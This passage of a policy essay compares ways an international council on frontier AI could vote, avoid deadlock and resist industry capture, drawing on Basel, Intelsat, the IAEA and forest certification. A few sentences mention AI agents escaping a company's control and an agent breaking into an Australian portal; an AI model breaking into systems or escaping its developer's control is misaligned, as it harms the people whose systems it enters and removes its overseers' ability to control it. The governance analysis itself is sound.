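| Basel Committee | 45 authorities from 28 jurisdictions | Consensus | The old standard stays | None until members write it into national rules | Comment and lobby from outside | Published drafts and peer reviews |
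| Drug council | 20 regulators and 6 industry associations | Consensus, or a vote of the regulators alone | Each regulator keeps its own requirements | None until regulators apply it | Help write guidelines but do not adopt them | Public consultation, with little part for patients |
| AI institutes' network | 9 countries and the EU | No formal procedure | Willing members go ahead | None | Mostly choose whether to supply models | Published tests and guidance |
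| UN bodies and their rivals | From 20 countries to 193 | Majority vote in the UN General Assembly, not yet known for China's organisation | No common rule | None | Join UN discussions | Public reports and sessions |
| 2026 agreements | Companies, with one government, several or none | Each signatory consents | Companies carry on under national law | None, though US regulators might punish a false promise | Sign, and set the standards in the American accord | No duty to publish audits |

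A council can avoid deadlock without achieving much. The AI institutes' network and the 2026 agreements avoided it mainly by imposing no binding obligations. The Basel Committee comes closest to what supporters of an AI council want, since its members agreed by consensus on rules that cost powerful companies money. But much of the delay in putting those rules into effect came later, in national lawmaking.

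### Majorities, opt-outs and provisional standards

If consensus fails, members can let a majority decide. This works well against a government that objects alone. It works less well against a bloc, as the German school plan showed, and hardly at all when the outvoted government controls whatever the decision is about, such as access to its data centres.

Opt-outs let willing members go ahead without a reluctant one. They suit joint tests and incident reports, which remain useful if one government is missing. They work poorly for limits on development, because a government that opts out benefits from the others' restraint while remaining free to race ahead. A council can at least make opting out uncomfortable by publishing grades, as the Basel reviewers do. It could also make each opt-out expire after a year, requiring the government to state its reasons again.

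A provisional standard can apply while governments are still arguing. Suppose the AI institutes drafted a common test, and it applied after 90 days unless nine of 12 governments rejected it. A reluctant government would need eight allies to stop the test, whereas under consensus, it could block the test alone. The EU already uses a similar rule for changes to the AI Act's computing threshold.

Such a rule can only be as strong as the national laws behind it, because a regulator usually can't enforce a council's draft until its legislature has given it the power. It also gives different governments a reason to stall, since those that like the provisional test will be in no hurry to replace it. An expiry date would instead reward stalling by governments that want no test. It might work better to keep the test in force but require a vote on it every year, and to let a simple majority update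 technical details.

### Intelsat's weighted votes

Members can also give some votes more weight than others. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, weighted votes by how much each member used the system. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 under an interim agreement. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, but 14 kinds of important decision needed at least 12.5% more. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. The other three countries' votes were then enough, so the Europeans could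 delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely.

A permanent treaty replaced this agreement in 1973. The Japanese space agency, JAXA, publishes the text of Article IX, which set up a board of about 20 governors, plus up to five for regional groups of smaller users. The governors had to try for unanimity. If they failed, a proposal on a matter of substance could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors supported it, and they had two thirds of the weighted votes;
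- all the governors except three supported it, whatever their weight.

No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others shared any excess equally. With 40%, the United States could stop a proposal from passing by weight, because the other governors together had only 60%. But it needed three other governors on its side to block a proposal that all the rest supported, just as a German interior minister now needs three allies.

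Writers on AI cite Intelsat because the leading power shared control of a technology it could have built alone. The United States wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system serving only rich countries. The founders signed an agreement two years after the American law that started the project. Forethought attributes this speed to American urgency, the small number of founders and the decision to postpone the hardest questions to a later treaty. The United States got early control in return for a promise to renegotiate, and it lost its majority as a result.

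Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52% of the votes. Major decisions, such as whether to release an AI model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The suggested founders are nine countries that either share intelligence with the United States or supply essential parts of the chip industry. Companies could buy non-voting shares.

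Both proposals are about building AI together rather than overseeing companies that already build it. Intelsat's members received satellite service and a return on their investment, while members of an oversight council would mostly take on obligations. Governments also led much of the early work on satellites and controlled all the rockets, whereas private companies lead the development of frontier AI. But the United States depends on its allies for chips and chip-making machines more than it ever did for satellites, which should make it more willing to share some control.

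The precedent's greatest limit is that the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival system. Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes give its allies a real vote, but it provides no evidence that weighted voting can keep two rival powers in one council.

### An invented council of 12

Suppose 12 governments set up a council on frontier AI. The United States has 60% of the computing power for frontier models, China has 20%, and the other ten members have 2% each. The table compares four voting rules, including Intelsat's, with computing power in place of satellite use. Under Intelsat's cap, the United States would have 40% of the votes, China about 21.8%, and each of the others about 3.8%.

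| A proposal passes if | Who can block it | Can the ten smaller members overrule both powers? |
|---|---|---|
| all 12 members agree | Any member | No |
| 9 of 12 agree | Any four members | Yes |
| 9 of 12 agree and have two thirds of the computing power | The United States alone, or any four members | No |
| 9 of 12 agree, or at least four agree and have two thirds of the capped votes (Intelsat) | The United States with three others, China with four, or nine of the ten smaller members | Yes |

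Under the simple rule of 9 out of 12, the smaller members could vote to delay every model above a certain threshold, although they have only a fifth of the computing power. No government that hosts a frontier developer would have agreed to the rule, and probably none would enforce it. The United States and China would be more likely to leave the council or never join.

Adding the computing requirement gives the United States a veto, because the other 11 members have only 40% of the computing power. China gets no veto, because the members other than China have 80%. The requirement has no other effect, because any nine members that include the United States have at least 76% of the computing power. The rule therefore means "nine members, including the United States", which China would have little reason to accept.

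If the requirement were more than 80%, China would have a veto as well. Deadlock would still be less likely with two vetoes than with 12. If each government independently had a 95% chance of accepting a draft, all 12 would accept it 54% of the time, while both powers and at least seven others would accept it 90% of the time. If each power had only a 50% chance of accepting and the other governments' chances stayed the same, the improvement would be smaller, from 15% to 25%.

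Intelsat's voting formula would give the two powers and any two other members here about 69% of the capped votes, so four governments could impose a rule on the remaining eight. Yet nine other members could overrule both powers. The formula worked for Intelsat partly because its members seldom needed it and made most of their early decisions unanimously.

Weighting votes by computing power would also reward governments for building more data centres, even though the council may want to slow development. The IAEA instead guarantees board seats to the ten countries that its outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager, Harack and colleagues describe this arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) and suggest a similar one for AI, balanced by seats for countries without frontier developers. Other countries would accept a guaranteed seat more easily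 than a veto, but it may not be enough to persuade the United States or China to join.

### Small groups that start alone

A few governments can avoid many vetoes by starting without the others. The United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the first Intelsat negotiations because it expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. Trager and colleagues recommend that some governments consider starting early, partly because an existing alternative may persuade the others to reach a broad agreement.

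Starting early works best for governments that other governments need. The United States and Britain had the largest financial centres when they pressured the rest of the Basel Committee in 1987, and Intelsat's founders included the country with the best satellites. The governments behind the September 2026 leaders' call don't have the leading developers, and their market lacks comparable weight without the rest of the EU, so others could ignore a standard they set.

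The governments left out are also at a disadvantage. Developing countries hurt by the financial crisis had little influence on the new rules that followed. A small group of AI regulators could reduce this unfairness by publishing its drafts and letting outside governments comment before the rules became hard to change. It could also state in its founding text what a newcomer must do to get a vote.

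### Will a crisis break the deadlock?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that binding global rules for AI may become possible only after a crisis. It compares three earlier crises and concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when it harms all the major powers alike, its cause is clear, suitable institutions already exist, and somebody has recognised authority to act.

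The 2008 financial crisis met all four conditions. Banks were failing in every major economy, officials understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries could act at once. The 2017 WannaCry attack met some. It locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act or a prepared procedure. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments argued about its origin, competed for vaccines and left the World Health Organization (WHO) without enforcement powers.

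Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft agreements before they are politically possible. Their example is an amendment to phase down coolants known as HFCs, which was ready years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016. For AI, they recommend drafting agreements in separate parts that governments can combine to fit the emergency, and settling red lines beforehand. They would also give the AI institutes a formal role in crises.

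The advice is good, but the four conditions are less certain than they look, because they come from the same three crises they are supposed to explain. COVID-19 also shows that an institution alone does not ensure coordination. The WHO had an emergency committee, a legal framework and decades of experience, but governments still acted separately.

An AI crisis would probably harm some major powers more than others. If a company's agents escape its control, the damage may fall mostly on other countries, as it did when an American company's agent broke into an Australian portal. The countries harmed would then want strict rules, and the developer's government would have a reason to play the incident down. So far, the incidents of 2026 resemble the WannaCry attack more than the 2008 financial crisis. Several statements followed within months, but none is binding.

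The pressure for reform that follows a crisis also fades, as the slow completion of Basel III showed. A treaty drafted before a crisis should therefore set dates for its measures to take effect, starting with those that companies will resist most, because those will be hardest to pass a year after the crisis.

### Keeping companies from steering the rules

Governments can keep companies from voting, as the drug council does when it adopts a guideline. This has no drawback and stops companies from blocking a rule directly, but it offers little protection if they have already shaped the draft. Banks never had a vote in Basel either, and according to Lall they still got the decision they wanted most.

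Public funding removes an obvious form of dependence, and a secretariat as small as the drug council's would be cheap, but technical expertise costs more. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a report that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, about a hundred times the drug council's budget for 2017. If governments fund the office but not enough of their own scientists, the companies will continue to supply the evidence.

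Published drafts help outsiders only if they appear early, as small banks learned from Basel II. A council should start by publishing the question it wants to answer and the evidence it has received, including who supplied it. If the council adopts a threshold that a government's own testers consider too lax, a published dissent gives parliaments and journalists a starting point for questioning the decision.

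The cases offer little evidence about limits on moving between regulators and companies. The Basel Committee's personal ties to the banks' main lobby group are a reason for concern, but they do not prove that those ties changed a rule. A long ban on such moves would be risky for AI because so many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer. It seems more sensible to let the institutes hire these people, keep them away from decisions about their former employers, and make senior officials wait a year or two before joining a company whose models they have tested.

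Independent testers address the most serious problem, that a company helps to measure its own risk. Their independence depends on who chooses and pays them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the White House accord provides for no common auditor appointed by the government, so a company could look for the most lenient auditor. By contrast, a Connecticut law signed in June 2026 created a pilot programme in which independent organisations check AI systems against safety objectives set by the state, as *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) reports.

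A council could also supervise the testers. More than 40 organisations certify forests and wood products for the Forest Stewardship Council, and one separate body checks all the certifiers, according to Trager and colleagues. An AI council could keep a list of approved testers, assign one to each developer and remove any that repeatedly gave overly favourable results. Developers could pay testers through a common fund, so that no tester depended on a particular client.

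The Forest Stewardship Council also gives outside groups real power. Its general assembly has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so companies cannot outvote everyone else. A council of governments would find it hard to give outside groups a vote, but it could give them paid seats in its working groups.

Of these safeguards, independent testing would probably make the largest difference, provided testers have a legal right to see the models. The others help officials resist pressure but give them no way to check whether a company's evidence is true.

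### When a cure for one problem worsens another

Voting rules also affect how many governments a company has to persuade to block a decision. If all 12 members of the invented council must agree, a developer can stop a strict test by persuading the weakest member. If nine votes are enough, it has to persuade four. With the computing requirement, it only has to persuade the American government, to which most leading developers already have the best access. A rule that keeps the United States in the council may therefore also give those companies a way to block the council's decisions.

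Provisional standards concentrate pressure on whoever writes the draft, because the text applies unless a large majority rejects it. If developers supply the first version, they could get their own tests adopted without a vote. Such a standard needs more outside review than an ordinary proposal, even though it was made provisional to save time.

Secrecy involves a similar trade-off, because confidential talks help ministers compromise but hide who gave way. A council could keep the talks private but publish the proposals from before and after them, which would show whose position had changed. It could not publish every security warning, since a detailed description of how a model breaks into computers might help others do the same. Parliamentary committees that already handle intelligence could read the unpublished warnings in confidence.

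Emergency powers pose the greatest risk to scrutiny. Wilkinson and colleagues see the greater concentration of authority in a crisis as an advantage, because leaders can bypass the usual vetoes. Germany's pandemic meetings show why parliaments may object. Wilkinson and colleagues do want emergency powers to be defined in advance and subject to democratic accountability. For example, a parliament could let its government agree at short notice to suspend a model for 30 days, but require a vote before any extension.

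Measures to prevent capture can cause deadlock. If an AI council adopted three chambers like the Forest Stewardship Council's and gave each a veto, every rule would need the consent of companies, campaigners and governments. Even ordinary consultation causes delay. The Basel Committee's usual 90-day consultation period would be reasonable for a permanent test but too slow for a warning about a model released last week.

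### Certifying countries instead of models

An agreement achieves little if members do not carry it out. Trager and colleagues would deal with this through jurisdictional certification. A new organisation would certify countries, and each certified country would regulate its own companies. To qualify, a country would need suitable laws and an authority able to enforce them. In one version, it would license:

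- models whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ computing operations;
- the companies that train such models;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

Certified countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. The organisation would need no power to punish anyone, because customs officers and regulators in each member country would enforce these restrictions.

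Aviation and shipping already work this way. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, checks how well countries supervise their airlines and publishes the results. If American officials find that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can bar its airlines from the United States. Ships from a country that neglects international maritime standards may have to wait for costly inspections or be refused entry to port.

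Trager and colleagues add a stronger version in which a country keeps its certificate only if it enforces the trade ban against others. Under most agreements, punishing an offender takes an unpopular decision that each government would rather leave to another. Under this rule, a government that did nothing would be breaking its own law. The danger is that if a large market left, the others might decide the ban was no longer worth the lost trade, and more might leave.

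There are good reasons to certify countries. The organisation would not have to examine secret model weights, so governments with leading developers would find certification easier to accept. It could also monitor companies for a small country that asked it to. And it would not need to declare any particular model safe, which no one can yet do reliably. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot serve as certificates of safety, but still proposes a treaty under which a network of institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. That would give the institutes far more power than they have now, and the United States and China would have to let foreigners pause their companies' development.

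A trade ban would be harder to enforce for AI than for aviation, because a customs officer can recognise an aircraft but can't tell which AI model designed a machine part or wrote its software. The ban would also miss models that developers use only internally and, like Belfield's plan to restrict chip exports, would put little pressure on the United States.

The plan therefore depends on American participation. This is not completely implausible, since the United States already restricts who may buy advanced chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to an American rule, withdrawn in May 2025, that linked access to verifiable compliance. The government was willing to set such conditions, but it has been much less willing to accept conditions set by anyone else.

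Certification would also reopen the question of voting, because somebody has to decide that a country has failed, and under consensus that country could block the decision. At a minimum, it should lose its vote on its own case. Outside examiners should write the assessment and publish it before the members vote, so that a majority that wanted to spare an important ally would have to do so openly.

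### One council or several?

Mengesha doubts that governments should aim for a single global arrangement. A single arrangement would require them to agree on the threats, the standards and the means of enforcement while they distrust one another and hide what they know. Mengesha proposes starting in several places, with national registries of emergency plans, agreements between pairs of countries, and projects in particular industries. Their procedures would need to be compatible but not identical. More governments could join as trust grew, and participants could begin learning from the mistakes of an imperfect system while still negotiating a better one.

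Several overlapping bodies clearly help prevent deadlock, because a government that blocks one does not stop the rest. In 2026, the AI institutes published joint guidance and the UN panel produced its first report, although the United States had voted against the panel. Capture is also harder in one respect, since a company that persuades one regulator still has to deal with the others. Independent bodies can also check one another's results.

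But a company can also choose the body that asks least of it. Governments can likewise point to their membership of one forum when another asks for something difficult. Small countries have too few specialists to follow a dozen working groups, so they may have less influence over many bodies than over one. Mengesha argues that partial arrangements are better than none, but does not compare them with a single council that decides by majority vote and has a modest remit.

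The best arrangement probably depends on the task. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, reaches a similar conclusion. Countries acting together can recognise one another's certificates and trace the use of models across borders, which no single regulator can see. National authorities and the companies that sell access to models can intervene while a model is running.

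Several bodies can run tests, because a second method may reveal a danger that the first missed. Incident reports can also come through several channels, provided they all use the same form and someone combines the reports. Otherwise, three bodies might each receive one report of the same agent breaking into a computer system and treat it as an isolated case.

Limits on development, by contrast, would need a single threshold. If three bodies set three different ones, a developer will try to work under the highest, and governments with stricter rules will worry about falling behind. The countries that host the leading developers would have to agree on the threshold and on what happens when a model crosses it. They could do that in a council of 12 or in bilateral talks, but the other bodies could not do it for them.
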